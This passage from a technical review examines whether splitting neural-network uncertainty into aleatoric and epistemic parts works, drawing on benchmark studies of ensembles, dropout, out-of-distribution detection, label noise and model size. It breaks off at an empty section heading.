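The largest of these tests compared nineteen methods on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Twelve of them, including deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, produce several predictions per image, so Mucsányi and colleagues could split the entropy of the predictions into the two parts. They computed the rank correlation between the parts across test images, which is 1 if the images have the same order on both parts and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods on ImageNet, and at least 0.93 for eleven of them on CIFAR-10. Another split, based on Bregman divergences, gave similar results.

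Some of this correlation comes from how the softmax works. In an ensemble that chooses between two classes, each member's logit is the difference between its two raw scores. Half the members might have a logit one unit above the average, and the other half one unit below.

| Average logit | Members' probabilities for the preferred class | Aleatoric part (nats) | Epistemic part (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
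| 0 | 0.73 and 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.95 and 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.99 and 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.01 |

The members' logits differ by the same amount in every row, but the softmax turns this into a smaller difference in probability when the members are confident. Both parts of the uncertainty are therefore larger for an input near the boundary between the classes, even if ignorance about that input is no greater.

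The ceiling on entropy links the aleatoric and epistemic parts in the opposite direction, because their sum cannot exceed it. An input with the maximum aleatoric part must therefore have an epistemic part of zero. In the earlier example with 40 percent wrong labels, if all members have learned the noise rate, disagreement can reach at most the 0.75 nats left below the ceiling. Discarding the aleatoric part does not remove this limit on the epistemic part.

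However, the two estimates can be highly correlated even when the split has worked. If ambiguous pictures are also rare in the training data, both noise and ignorance are high on them, so accurate estimates of the two have to be correlated. De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2026) prove a simple version of this in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*. Mucsányi and colleagues had anticipated the objection and compared human disagreement about ImageNet pictures with the models' epistemic uncertainty. They estimated that the unavoidable correlation was at most 0.45, well below the correlation they observed.

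Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, used about fifty human labels per CIFAR-10 test image to measure each image's ambiguity and the model's excess error on it. These measurements had a correlation of 0.87. Most of the correlation between estimated aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty on CIFAR-10 may therefore come from the data and the model's errors, so the ImageNet result is better evidence against separating the two.

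Human labels also allow a direct check of whether uncertainty scores reflect ambiguity. On ImageNet, the scores of almost all methods had a rank correlation of only 0.37 to 0.46 with the entropy of the human labels. One exception was a detector that measures distances between network features, whose scores were unrelated to human disagreement and had a correlation of 0.15 with an ordinary classifier's uncertainty. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest pairing two separate scores like these instead of splitting a single score into parts.

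### Changing the noise and the data separately

De Jong and colleagues changed noise and ignorance one at a time and recorded how the aleatoric and epistemic parts of the uncertainty responded, rather than relying on the correlation between the two parts. To change ignorance, they trained models on between 1 and 100 percent of the available data. As the dataset grows, the epistemic part should fall and the aleatoric part should stay constant. To change noise, they randomised the labels of between 0 and 100 percent of the training examples, which should raise the aleatoric part but not the epistemic part.

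Nobody can observe the true amounts of noise and ignorance, so they used the model's error rate as a stand-in for whichever one they were changing. The Uncertainty Disentanglement Error (UDE) combines four correlations with that error rate:

UDE = ¼ ( |r(A, noise) − 1| + |r(E, data) − 1| + |r(A, data)| + |r(E, noise)| )

Here A and E are the aleatoric and epistemic parts of the uncertainty, averaged over the test set, and "noise" and "data" name the experiment. For example, r(E, noise) is the correlation between the epistemic part and the error rate as the labels get noisier. A perfect split has a UDE of 0. A method that reported total uncertainty as both parts could score perfectly on the first two terms, since the total rises in both experiments, but the last two terms would then give it a UDE of 0.5.

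The next table shows averages over four datasets: CIFAR-10, small pictures of clothes, tabular wine measurements and recordings of brain signals. DropConnect is like dropout but switches off individual weights, and Flipout learns a mean and a variance for each weight in the last layers. In the Gaussian-logit split, each network predicts a mean and a variance for every logit.

| Method | UDE, entropy split | UDE, Gaussian-logit split |
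|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.460 | 0.729 |
| DropConnect | 0.459 | 0.564 |
| Flipout | 0.363 | 0.507 |
| Deep ensemble (10 networks) | 0.434 | 0.590 |

The entropy split is better for every method. Flipout has the lowest average, and deep ensembles do not come first on any of the four datasets, although De Jong and colleagues name them as the best choice in their conclusion.

Most of the remaining error comes from each part responding to the wrong change. On CIFAR-10, for instance, the aleatoric part rose as the dataset grew, probably because a network can easily memorise a small training set and become overconfident. This doesn't affect an alarm based on the epistemic part, which depends on r(E, data) being high and r(E, noise) being low.

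An ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet met both conditions. The correlation between its epistemic part, measured by mutual information, and the error rate was 0.97 when the amount of data changed and 0.015 when the label noise changed. Smith and Gal had also used a different split, which takes the variance between the models' probabilities as the epistemic part. On the same ensemble, this variance had a correlation of 0.635 with label noise, so mutual information was clearly less affected by the noise.

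These correlations do not show how much each part of the uncertainty changes. A part that rises by 1 percent in step with the error rate has the same correlation as one that doubles. The correlations also describe averages over a test set, and de Jong and colleagues acknowledge that a good average does not guarantee a correct split for individual inputs.

The result also depends on how the ensemble was trained. When three networks were fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 from the same ImageNet weights, the UDE was 0.545, compared with 0.332 for networks trained from scratch. The fine-tuned networks hardly disagreed, and each part's correlation with the change it should have ignored was above 0.9. This fits the finding that language models disagree less when they share part of their training. This is a practical problem because many engineers start from a pretrained network to save computation.

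### Which part reacts to unfamiliar inputs

An epistemic uncertainty estimate that ignores label noise is useful as a warning only if it also rises on unfamiliar inputs. Mucsányi and colleagues tested this by mixing ordinary ImageNet images with corrupted copies that lowered accuracy by 27 percent. The score that best detected the corrupted copies often did not measure disagreement. The best of the twelve methods was a shallow ensemble, a single network with several output layers. When they scored it with the components of the entropy decomposition instead of its best score, it did no better than an ordinary classifier.

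Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026) point out in *Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough* that aleatoric scores detected OOD inputs better than epistemic ones in that benchmark's supplementary results, and that two other studies found the same. This is less surprising for corrupted pictures than for new classes. Blur can make a picture ambiguous, and a network may have learned from blurred training pictures that blur makes the label uncertain. A higher aleatoric score would then be correct.

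De Jong and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving classes out of the training data one at a time and testing whether each part could detect the missing class. Without labels for the missing class, a network can't learn how noisy that class is, so they expected the aleatoric part to have an AUROC of about 0.5. The table gives the AUROCs of the aleatoric and epistemic parts, in that order, for the entropy split.

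| Dataset | Monte Carlo dropout | Flipout | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.65 / 0.65 | 0.63 / 0.58 | 0.69 / 0.70 |
| Clothes | 0.76 / 0.76 | 0.66 / 0.58 | 0.78 / 0.79 |
| Wine | 0.94 / 0.67 | 0.98 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.95 |
| Brain signals | 0.51 / 0.51 | 0.51 / 0.51 | 0.52 / 0.52 |

The aleatoric part detected the missing class about as well as the epistemic part for deep ensembles, and sometimes much better for the other methods. De Jong and colleagues therefore left this test out of the UDE. They suggest the network's internal representation puts the missing class in the same region as known classes. If that region lies between two known classes, the average logit is near zero and both parts rise, as in the first row of the softmax example.

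Flipout had the lowest UDE with the entropy split, but its epistemic part was worse than the ensemble's at detecting the missing class in the CIFAR-10 and clothing images. A method can therefore respond correctly to more data and to noisier labels and still detect new classes poorly.

Aldomà and colleagues show mathematically why combining ensemble members can add only a limited amount of entropy. For any label, let p be the highest probability that any of the M members assigns to it. The average probability is at most p, and it is at least p/M because the member that assigns p contributes p/M to the average. The negative logarithm of the average therefore lies between −ln p and −ln p + ln M. Averaging over the labels shows that combining M members adds at most ln M to the entropy implied by the highest member probabilities, which is the same limit as the earlier one on mutual information.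 For five members the limit is 1.61 nats, so even complete disagreement falls short of the 2.30 nats possible with ten classes.

They argue that because the score is capped, inputs with different degrees of unfamiliarity can get the same score. This is true once the ensemble members disagree completely, but the cap lowers the AUROC only if many inputs come close to it, and adding members raises the cap. Their experimental results are a stronger argument against alarms based on epistemic uncertainty than the cap is.

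In one experiment, ensembles of five simple networks were trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on a mixture of 80 percent CIFAR-10 pictures and 20 percent pictures of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. The house numbers tended to have high total entropy, but their epistemic part was not systematically higher than that of the familiar pictures. Among pictures with a similar aleatoric part, the average epistemic part fell when the share of house numbers in the test set was larger, whereas it would have to rise to serve as a warning of unfamiliar inputs.

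Aldomà and colleagues go too far in concluding that total entropy does not really discriminate either, on the grounds that some familiar pictures have high entropy, as house numbers do. Suppose that 20 of 100 test pictures are house numbers, and that half of the 20 pictures with the highest entropy are house numbers. Flagging those 20 pictures would catch half of the house numbers and only 10 of the 80 familiar pictures. Half of the flags would be false, but the method would still do much better than chance.

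They also removed the most uncertain pictures step by step and measured accuracy on the rest. Ranking by the epistemic part gave the worst results, while the aleatoric part and the highest class probability did better. However, the networks classified only about 68 percent of the familiar pictures correctly. A test set of 100 pictures would therefore contain about 26 errors on familiar pictures and 20 on house numbers, so the score depends more on finding ordinary errors than on finding unfamiliar inputs.

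### Swapping the labels of cats and dogs

Aldomà and colleagues swapped up to half of the cat and dog labels in the CIFAR-10 training data to see how label noise affects the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. As the share of swapped labels grew, accuracy fell and average aleatoric uncertainty rose. Average epistemic uncertainty stayed roughly constant, falling at most slightly at high noise. Yet at every noise level, images with higher aleatoric uncertainty also tended to have higher epistemic uncertainty.

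These findings seem to conflict, since the parts respond separately to noise but remain correlated. They are compatible because they come from different comparisons. The averages compare networks trained with different amounts of noise, while the correlation compares different pictures under the same networks. The following invented values have both properties:

| Picture | Aleatoric, clean labels | Aleatoric, swapped labels | Epistemic, both cases |
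|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cat | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| Partly hidden cat | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| Blurred cat | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.10 |

Swapping the labels raises average aleatoric uncertainty from 0.3 to 0.6 and leaves average epistemic uncertainty at 0.06. But with or without this noise, the blurred cat has the highest uncertainty of both kinds and the clear cat has the lowest.

Aldomà and colleagues also report that the curve relating the aleatoric and epistemic parts hardly moved. If an upward-sloping curve did not move at all, pictures whose aleatoric part rose would normally have a larger epistemic part too. The curve does move in the table, where an epistemic part of 0.06 goes with an aleatoric part of 0.3 before the swap and 0.6 after it. In the experiment, the shift may have been too small to notice, because the swap directly affected only two of the ten classes and the curve was roughly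 logarithmic, so it was fairly flat at high aleatoric values.

Because the average is stable, an alarm threshold on the epistemic part would not need to change much if the labels became noisier, whereas a threshold on total entropy would. The correlation across pictures is still a problem, because blurred cats would set off the alarm before clear ones, even though cats are in the training data. The experiment did not test whether unfamiliar pictures became harder to detect as the labels got noisier.

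The result also limits how widely the earlier arithmetic on memorised labels applies, because all the ensemble members here were trained on the same wrong labels, which made them less likely to disagree.

### Different kinds of damage affect different scores

If the epistemic part does not respond to label noise, it cannot be used to detect bad labels. Scott, Luo and Ho (2026), in *Different Corruptions, Different Signals*, show this in federated learning, where several organisations or devices, called clients, train a shared model without exchanging data. They damaged 20 to 60 percent of the examples held by some of the ten clients, giving images random wrong labels in some runs and adding noise to the pixels in others. They then tested which scores could distinguish a client's damaged examples from its intact ones.

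An entropy decomposition of 20 Monte Carlo dropout predictions gave the aleatoric and epistemic parts. Another score was the cross-entropy loss, −ln p, where p is the predicted probability of the label supplied with the picture. The table gives the AUROC, with damaged examples as the positive class, averaged over hundreds of training runs.

| Damage | Dataset | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part | Loss |
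|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | CIFAR-10 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Wrong labels | House numbers | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Noisy pixels | CIFAR-10 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Noisy pixels | House numbers | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

Neither part of the entropy detects wrong labels, because both depend only on the picture. If a model gives a clear picture of a cat a probability of 0.9 for "cat" and 0.01 for "truck", its entropy is the same whichever label comes with the picture, but its loss is 0.1 if the label is "cat" and 4.6 if it is "truck". The loss became less reliable, though, as more labels were wrong. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC fell from 0.93 with the fewest wrong labels to 0.70 with the most, which would be expected if the model gradually learned the wrong labels.

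An engineer who relied on uncertainty to check data quality would have noticed the noisy pixels but missed the wrong labels, which did more harm. Wrong labels lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to 39 points, whereas noisy pixels raised it slightly, probably because training on varied images made the model more robust.

For noisy pixels, the aleatoric part was again the better detector, but its performance depended on how it was estimated. Scott and colleagues also trained a separate output to predict each picture's noise variance. On noisy house numbers, its AUROC was 0.28, meaning that it usually ranked the damaged pictures as cleaner than the intact ones. They could not explain why. Their study concerns damaged examples of known classes, so it does not show how either part would respond to a new class.

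### What the two quantities estimate

One response to these results is that the entropy split cannot measure what researchers expect it to. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) points out that people use "aleatoric" for several quantities, including the noise in the training data, the noise in the test data and the average entropy of the models' predictions. The paper defines the irreducible part of the uncertainty as the entropy that the prediction would still have after unlimited new data. The average entropy of the current models' predictions is only an estimate of this quantity, and mutual information is only an estimate of how much the entropy would fall. Both estimates can be far off.

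This happens even when the calculation is exact. Suppose a model starts by treating every possible bias of a coin as equally plausible. It gives heads a probability of 0.5, so its total uncertainty is 0.693 nats. The average entropy over all possible biases is 0.5 nats, so the mutual information is 0.193 nats.

| True coin | Entropy left after unlimited flips | True reduction | Mutual information at the start |
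|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0.693 | 0 | 0.193 |
| Heads 99 percent of the time | 0.056 | 0.637 | 0.193 |

Mutual information is correct on average over all the coins that were plausible under the model, but wrong for both of these. Neural networks add further error, because a handful of trained networks only roughly represents all the models that remain plausible given the data. Bickford Smith and colleagues suggest that mutual information is often better understood as a measure of how much one new label would reveal about the model's parameters. They also reject the widely repeated claim that only epistemic uncertainty rises away from the training data. The missing-class tests support this rejection, since the aleatoric part rose there too.

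An alternative approach starts from the decision that someone will make with the prediction. Uncertainty is then the expected loss, under the model's beliefs, from the action that looks best under those beliefs. If the task is to guess a number and the penalty is the squared error, the best guess is the mean and the expected loss is the variance. If the task is to state probabilities and the penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability given to the actual outcome, the expected loss is the entropy. If the penalty counts wrong answers, the expected loss is one minus the highest probability. The purpose of the prediction determines which measure to use, so the approach requires being able to say what that purpose is.

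Paplhám and colleagues accept that mutual information measures a useful quantity, regret, which is a model's expected loss minus that of the best possible predictor. If the loss is −ln p and the model has an exact Bayesian posterior, mutual information equals the expected regret under that posterior. They argue that researchers should state which decision an epistemic score is meant to support, because a score that identifies high-regret inputs may not be good at OOD detection.

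Regret and ambiguity are not independent in practice. Suppose a model gives a picture a probability of 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog", and people label the picture as follows:

| Share of people who say "cat" | Model's expected loss | Best possible loss | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 70% | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.15 |
| 50% | 1.20 | 0.69 | 0.51 |

The model makes the same prediction in every row, but its regret grows with the ambiguity it failed to learn. This may explain much of the 0.87 correlation on CIFAR-10, where networks usually train on a single label per picture. When Paplhám and colleagues trained networks on the full set of human labels for eight other image datasets, regret made up a smaller share of the loss, and the correlation between loss and regret fell from a median of 0.95 to 0.76.

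They then ranked fourteen methods by how well their epistemic scores detected regret, and again by how well they detected OOD inputs. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.18 for closely related OOD images and 0.04 for unrelated ones. Chance variation between training runs cannot explain these low correlations, because repeating the regret test with a different random seed gave almost the same ranking (correlation 0.93). The median correlation on the other image datasets was 0.21. The rankings agreed better on a collection of faces labelled with apparent ages, at 0.64 and 0.47, and somewhat better on CIFAR-10 under other loss functions.

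The disagreement is unsurprising because the best possible OOD score depends only on how common an input is among familiar inputs and among unfamiliar ones, not on its label. Regret can be high even for a common input, and some rare inputs are easy to classify.

This supports using mutual information as a measure, but not as a way to detect unfamiliar inputs. An epistemic score with a poor AUROC on house numbers will miss house numbers, though it may still be good at finding inputs with high regret. Regret is also hard to measure outside such benchmarks because it requires many human labels per input. It counts every departure from those labels as ignorance, including errors that occur because the model is too simple for the task.

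### When splitting the uncertainty helps

Whether an alarm should ignore the aleatoric part depends on whether that part is higher on ordinary or OOD inputs. In a hypothetical example for the earlier formula for normally distributed scores, the aleatoric part averages 0.5 nats on ordinary inputs and 0.9 on OOD inputs, with a standard deviation of 0.4 in both groups. The epistemic part averages 0.10 on ordinary inputs and 0.15 on OOD inputs, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Noisy labels then raise the average aleatoric part on ordinary inputs to 0.9 and change nothing else.

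| Training labels | AUROC, aleatoric part | AUROC, epistemic part |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Noisy | 0.50 | 0.64 |

When labels are clean, the aleatoric part of the uncertainty provides most of the information about whether an input is unfamiliar, so ignoring it makes detection worse. Label noise removes that information, which makes the epistemic part the better choice for detecting unfamiliar inputs, even though it works no better than before. The same would be true if many ordinary inputs were ambiguous, as in the collection of ambiguous handwritten digits, provided that the models agreed about the ambiguity.

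The experiments in this section do not show how often the second row describes real networks. The tests on new classes and house numbers mostly used well-labelled data, which favours the aleatoric part, and the tests with deliberately wrong labels did not include unfamiliar inputs. The brain recordings come closest to combining noisy labels with unfamiliar inputs, since de Jong and colleagues suspect that the recordings' labels are noisy, and both parts were near chance on them. Pan and colleagues found that label noise weakened OOD detection even for ensembles, which is another reason not to assume that the epistemic part will remain reliable when labels are noisy.

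Separating noise from ignorance can also help people decide what to do when a model signals that it is uncertain. De Jong and colleagues give the example of taking another picture when an object is hidden in a photograph, whereas a human expert could help when the object is in plain view but unfamiliar. This works only if the estimates of noise and ignorance are correct for the individual photograph. Paplhám and colleagues used similar estimates to decide which inputs a model should refuse to answer, on two datasets where loss and regret clearly differed. A weighted sum of the two estimates came only 4 and 9 percent closer to the best possible decisions than a single score did, and both methods remained far from the best possible.

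An engineer can repeat the missing-class test for a particular application, using the noisy labels that the model will train on. The engineer leaves out one class at a time, trains the ensemble on the rest, and compares the AUROC of total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The networks should start from the same weights as the deployed ones, because networks fine-tuned from one pretrained network may make nearly identical predictions.

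## Experiments on the amount of data and the size of the model

De Jong and colleagues trained on growing shares of a dataset to check that epistemic uncertainty falls as data accumulate. It should fall on familiar inputs, but it can flag unfamiliar inputs only if it stays higher on them. In theory, it may or may not do so. In the straight-line example, 2600 observations left almost no extra spread at a remote input, while a Gaussian process with a local kernel kept all of its extra spread there. Engineers usually enlarge the dataset and the model together, so only experiments that change one at a time can show which of them makes uncertainty worse at flagging unfamiliar inputs.

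### More data for the same model

Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, tested six methods on a problem where they knew the correct class probabilities everywhere. Each input is a point in a plane and belongs to one of two classes. Its direction from the origin is random, and its distance follows a distribution that depends on the class. The classes overlap, so even a perfect classifier would be unsure about many points. They generated two such datasets, A and B, and trained on 250 to 10,000 points. Most points in A lie within 30 of the origin, and most in B within 20. For unfamiliar test points, they used distances of 80 to 120 and 700 to 1000.

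Four of the methods use neural networks with ReLU units: an ordinary ensemble, an ensemble with a modified loss, Monte Carlo dropout, and an evidential network, which outputs a distribution over class probabilities instead of a single set. The other two are a Gaussian process and a Dirichlet process mixture model, which estimates each class's density across the plane and computes class probabilities from those densities. Grefsrud and colleagues measured epistemic uncertainty as the standard deviation of the predicted class probability across the models that are plausible under a given method.

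| Method | Ordinary points, as data grew | Unfamiliar points, as data grew |
|---|---|---|
| Both ensembles, dropout | Fell or stayed constant | About zero throughout |
| Evidential network | Rose | About zero, except at the nearer points in A, where it rose |
| Gaussian process | Fell or stayed constant | High, but falling |
| Dirichlet process mixture | Fell or stayed constant | High; rose in A, fell in B |

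The ensembles and dropout gave almost no warning even with 250 points, so more data could not weaken it much. The one exception was an ensemble trained on 5000 points from A, whose members diverged. Far from the data, the networks' class probabilities were close to 0 or 1, as Ulmer and Cinà's analysis of ReLU networks would suggest, which leaves little room for disagreement. If the probabilities average p, their standard deviation cannot exceed √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 for p = 0.5 but only 0.03 for p = 0.999.

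This certainty was sometimes correct. In B, the networks' probabilities at the edge of the ordinary data matched the true ones almost perfectly, because points far from the origin belong almost entirely to one class. In A, the networks misjudged the probabilities at the edge. Epistemic uncertainty stayed flat or fell in both cases, so it did not distinguish extrapolations that happened to be correct from those that were wrong.

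At every training size, the Gaussian process gave probabilities near 0.5 and high uncertainty at the unfamiliar points. Its uncertainty still fell as the data grew, because the method estimates the kernel's output variance τ² from the training data, and that estimate shrank. The earlier comparison with the straight line treated τ as known.

Grefsrud and colleagues also tested an extreme case of label noise by giving both classes the same distribution, so the input carried no information about the label. A constant probability of 0.5 fits such data well, and as the dataset grew, the fitted output variance quickly approached zero. The Gaussian process then predicted about 0.5 with almost no epistemic uncertainty everywhere, including far from the training data.

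A Gaussian process classifier converts its function's value into a probability with an S-shaped curve. If this is the usual logistic curve, its slope at 0.5 is 1/4, so a standard deviation τ of 0.1 in the function limits the probability's standard deviation to 0.025. Total entropy would be no better at detecting distribution shift, because it is at its maximum of 0.693 nats on every input. The labels looked random wherever there were data, and with the fitted kernel the model also predicted probabilities near 0.5 across the rest of the plane.

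The Dirichlet process mixture did not have this problem. Far from the data it also predicted about 0.5, but with a standard deviation of about 0.29, the value expected if every probability between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. It was less reliable on dataset A, where its predictions for unfamiliar points drifted away from 0.5 as the amount of data grew, probably because of numerical errors with very small densities.

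Grefsrud and colleagues warn against generalising from three small synthetic datasets. Replacing ReLU with tanh, a bounded activation function, sometimes made the networks' uncertainty rise on unfamiliar points without reducing accuracy, but the effect was not consistent across datasets or training set sizes.

### Statistical and systematic uncertainty in particle physics

Particle physicists can test the same question on much larger datasets because they simulate the data. Bahl, Elmer and colleagues (2026), in *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once*, had 1.1 million simulated collisions and trained networks to predict scattering amplitudes, which physicists use to calculate how likely each outcome of a collision is. The paper calls the epistemic part of the regression split "statistical" uncertainty and the aleatoric part "systematic".

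An earlier paper by the same group, *Accurate Surrogate Amplitudes with Calibrated Uncertainties* (2024), added random noise to the training amplitudes and varied the size of the training set. It used a Bayesian neural network, which learns a distribution for each weight. With 5 percent noise, the statistical part of the uncertainty approached zero as the training set grew, while the systematic part plateaued near the noise level. With little data, the systematic part also depended on the size of the training set. The paper concludes that the split between the two parts is not uniquely defined unless the statistical part is negligible or the data are unlimited.

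When Bahl and colleagues trained ensembles on between 1.2 and 80 percent of the collisions, repeated runs on the smaller sets gave noticeably different values for both parts of the uncertainty. This variation disappeared above about 100,000 collisions. An estimate that is stable across runs can still be miscalibrated. In the earlier paper, the Bayesian network's statistical uncertainty was reasonably calibrated with a tenth of the training data, but too small by a factor of about two with all of it. The ensemble's statistical uncertainty was well calibrated at both sizes.

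The next table gives typical values from the 2024 paper as percentages of the amplitude, with the amount of data fixed.

| Noise added to the training data | Systematic, ensemble | Statistical, ensemble | Statistical, Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| 1% | 1.1 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| 5% | 5.0 | 0.96 | 0.59 |
| 10% | 10.1 | 1.5 | 0.85 |

With 5 percent noise, the ensemble's statistical part raises the total by only about 2 percent, so an alarm based on the total would barely register it. The statistical part also increases with the noise. *Accurate Surrogate Amplitudes with Calibrated Uncertainties* attributes this to the numerical difficulty of separating a small quantity from a large one, arguing that the statistical part should not depend on the noise. But we should expect some increase, because noisier data leave any fitted function less certain, as in linear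 regression.

Bahl and colleagues also tested the networks in a region without training data. They created this gap by removing all collisions in which the combined mass of the outgoing particles was within 40 GeV (a unit of energy that physicists also use for mass) of 200 GeV. The ensemble's statistical uncertainty rose inside the gap and returned to normal outside it. The Bayesian network's also rose inside the gap but stayed high at every other mass, so it gave little indication of where the data were missing. Evidential regression, which estimates both parts of the uncertainty with one network, showed no increase.

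The total uncertainty rose only modestly in the gap. The error also rose only modestly, because the amplitude changes slowly there and the networks could interpolate from both sides. The ensemble's uncertainty correctly indicated that data were missing, even though its predictions were still good. Grefsrud and colleagues' distant points are a harder test because they have training data on only one side.

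In ordinary use, the statistical part of the uncertainty is so small that physicists may ignore it. *How to Trust Learned Loop Amplitudes* (2026) does so, citing the finding that it was small compared with the systematic part. This is sensible for error bars on familiar collisions, but it discards the part that showed most clearly where the gap was.

### Larger models and smaller errors

The particle-physics experiments also show that a larger model can help an alarm by removing the apparent noise that a model too simple for its task adds, as in the engineering simulations. Networks with one hidden layer had a systematic uncertainty of 5 percent even with no noise in the data. This fell to 0.38 percent with five or six layers, and to about 0.005 percent in a network designed around the symmetries of the problem.

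Larger networks also shared fewer errors. Bahl and colleagues found that small networks with one hidden layer of 32 units greatly overestimated the largest amplitudes. Training them ten times longer did not help. Averaging an ensemble did not help either, because all its members made the same error. Networks with three layers of 128 units reduced this error by up to a factor of 100.

### Why a wide network may behave like an ensemble

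But larger models may also disagree less on unfamiliar inputs. Andreas Kirsch's *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* begins by comparing groups of networks instead of single networks. Suppose that on an unfamiliar input, separately trained networks give one of two classes an average probability of 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Averaging the predictions within groups of M networks reduces the standard deviation between groups to 0.2/√M.

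| Networks per group | Standard deviation between groups | Mutual information between groups (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 16 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 64 | 0.025 | 0.001 |

The evidence about the input is the same in every row, and the networks still disagree. The mutual information over all the networks is the sum of the disagreement between groups and the disagreement within them. Averaging the predictions in each group moves disagreement from between the groups to within them, where comparing the groups' final predictions cannot detect it.

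Kirsch hypothesizes that a wide network does something similar internally. Each layer adds up the outputs of many units, and many image classifiers average their features over the whole picture before the last step. If different parts of a network act like separate small models, its output is already an average. An ensemble of wide networks is then an ensemble of ensembles, and its members agree more as they get wider.

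Kirsch also links the idea to the theory of infinitely wide networks, and calls the link speculative. Kirsch's description of the theory, that all random starting weights lead to the same trained function, is too strong as a general statement. In the analysis by He and colleagues, infinitely wide networks still differ after training because each began as a different random function. The argument has to rest on the experiments.

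### From small networks to vision transformers

Kirsch divided 24 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 into groups of increasing size, from 24 single networks to two groups of 12. As the groups grew, the mutual information between them on pictures of house numbers shrank towards zero, and the AUROC for detecting house numbers slowly fell. The drop was modest but, according to Kirsch, large enough to separate the best detectors from simple ones such as softmax confidence. Part of the drop may come from noise, because two groups provide only two predictions to compare and so give a less precise estimate of disagreement than 24 networks do.

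The regrouping shows what averaging does, but not whether it happens inside a single network. To test this, Kirsch trained ensembles of ten simple networks on handwritten digits and made their hidden layers up to 64 times wider. Accuracy hardly changed, but mutual information fell on images of ordinary digits, ambiguous digits, clothes and house numbers, and the average gap between digits and clothes narrowed.

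The AUROC for detecting clothes still improved slightly. Mutual information fell most on the ordinary digits, so the ranking did not get worse, but an engineer would have to reset any alarm threshold taken from a narrower model. The result may not hold for harder images. Kirsch cites earlier work by Fellaji and Pennerath, who also found no deterioration on digits but found significant deterioration in similar ensembles trained on CIFAR-10.

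Kirsch then tried to recover the hidden disagreement from one of the widest networks. The method keeps the trained weights fixed and learns ten masks, each switching off some rows and columns of every layer. The training objective favors masks that differ from each other and keep the error on the training digits low. The ten resulting sub-networks had almost as much mutual information as ten separately trained networks of the same width, and they detected clothes about as well as an ensemble of narrower networks.

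This is consistent with an ensemble hidden inside the network, but the masks were trained to differ, so that training may have caused some of the disagreement. Even though the recovered ensemble's members disagreed, the entropy of their averaged prediction detected clothes less well than the original network's softmax entropy.

Kirsch turned large image classifiers into ensembles without further training. The method removes the final averaging over the picture, so that each tile gets its own prediction, and treats the tiles as ensemble members. Three kinds of residual network gave up to 7 × 7 tiles, and the vision transformer MaxViT gave up to 16 × 16. Kirsch tested them on ImageNet-v2, a newer and harder set of photographs of the same classes, by discarding the most uncertain pictures and measuring performance on the rest. This test measures how well uncertainty identifies errors, but it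 does not measure OOD detection.

With the residual networks, ranking pictures by disagreement among 49 tiles worked better overall than ranking them by the original network's entropy, although calibration was worse. After temperature scaling, the advantage remained only among pictures with low uncertainty. MaxViT needed a different score, which gave more weight to tiles with high logits. Kirsch describes the results as mixed but promising.

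### Later evidence on size

Later studies confirm that disagreement often shrinks in larger models but do not find that it disappears. In *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025) found that uncertainty on both ID and OOD inputs changes predictably with dataset and model size in vision and language tasks. In classical models where only one set of parameters fits, epistemic uncertainty falls in proportion to 1/n for n observations. That guarantee does not hold for networks with more parameters than the data can determine, and Rosso and colleagues conclude that even large datasets typically leave non-negligible epistemic uncertainty.

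Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how disagreement among ensemble members declines as language models grow. Disagreement fell in proportion to N^−γ, where N is the number of parameters and γ is between about 0.08 and 0.20, depending on the model family. A tenfold increase in size therefore reduces disagreement by 17 to 37 percent. The loss that remained after averaging, which includes the errors all members share, fell by 32 to 53 percent for the same increase. Disagreement thus accounts for a growing share of the avoidable loss even as it shrinks, although the rate depends on an uncertain estimate of the unavoidable loss.

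The amount of data mattered less. In small models that predict text one character at a time, disagreement changed little once training had used 25 bytes of text per parameter.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also tested specialised text: chess games, music notation, chemical formulas and computer-checked proofs. Disagreement was higher on this text than on ordinary web text, sometimes several times as high, and it also declined as model size increased. The higher disagreement is encouraging for OOD detection, but the results are averages over whole collections, not AUROCs for individual documents. Disagreement also rises on words that are hard to predict, so part of the difference may reflect difficulty rather than unfamiliarity. Some of the models had probably seen similar text in training.

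Ensembles of standard-sized models can also agree too much. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found very little disagreement among such models when they made predictions about connected items, such as the nodes of a sensor network. Under covariate shift, where errors increased, ensembling improved the log-likelihood of the correct answers by less than 3 percent. The members had different weights but computed nearly the same function. The paper attributes part of this to smoothing, in which each node's features mix with those of its neighbours, so averaging may again be involved. Young's collapse theorem describes another way that agreement can arise, in which training leads every member to the same best prediction.

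### Ambiguous questions and missing knowledge

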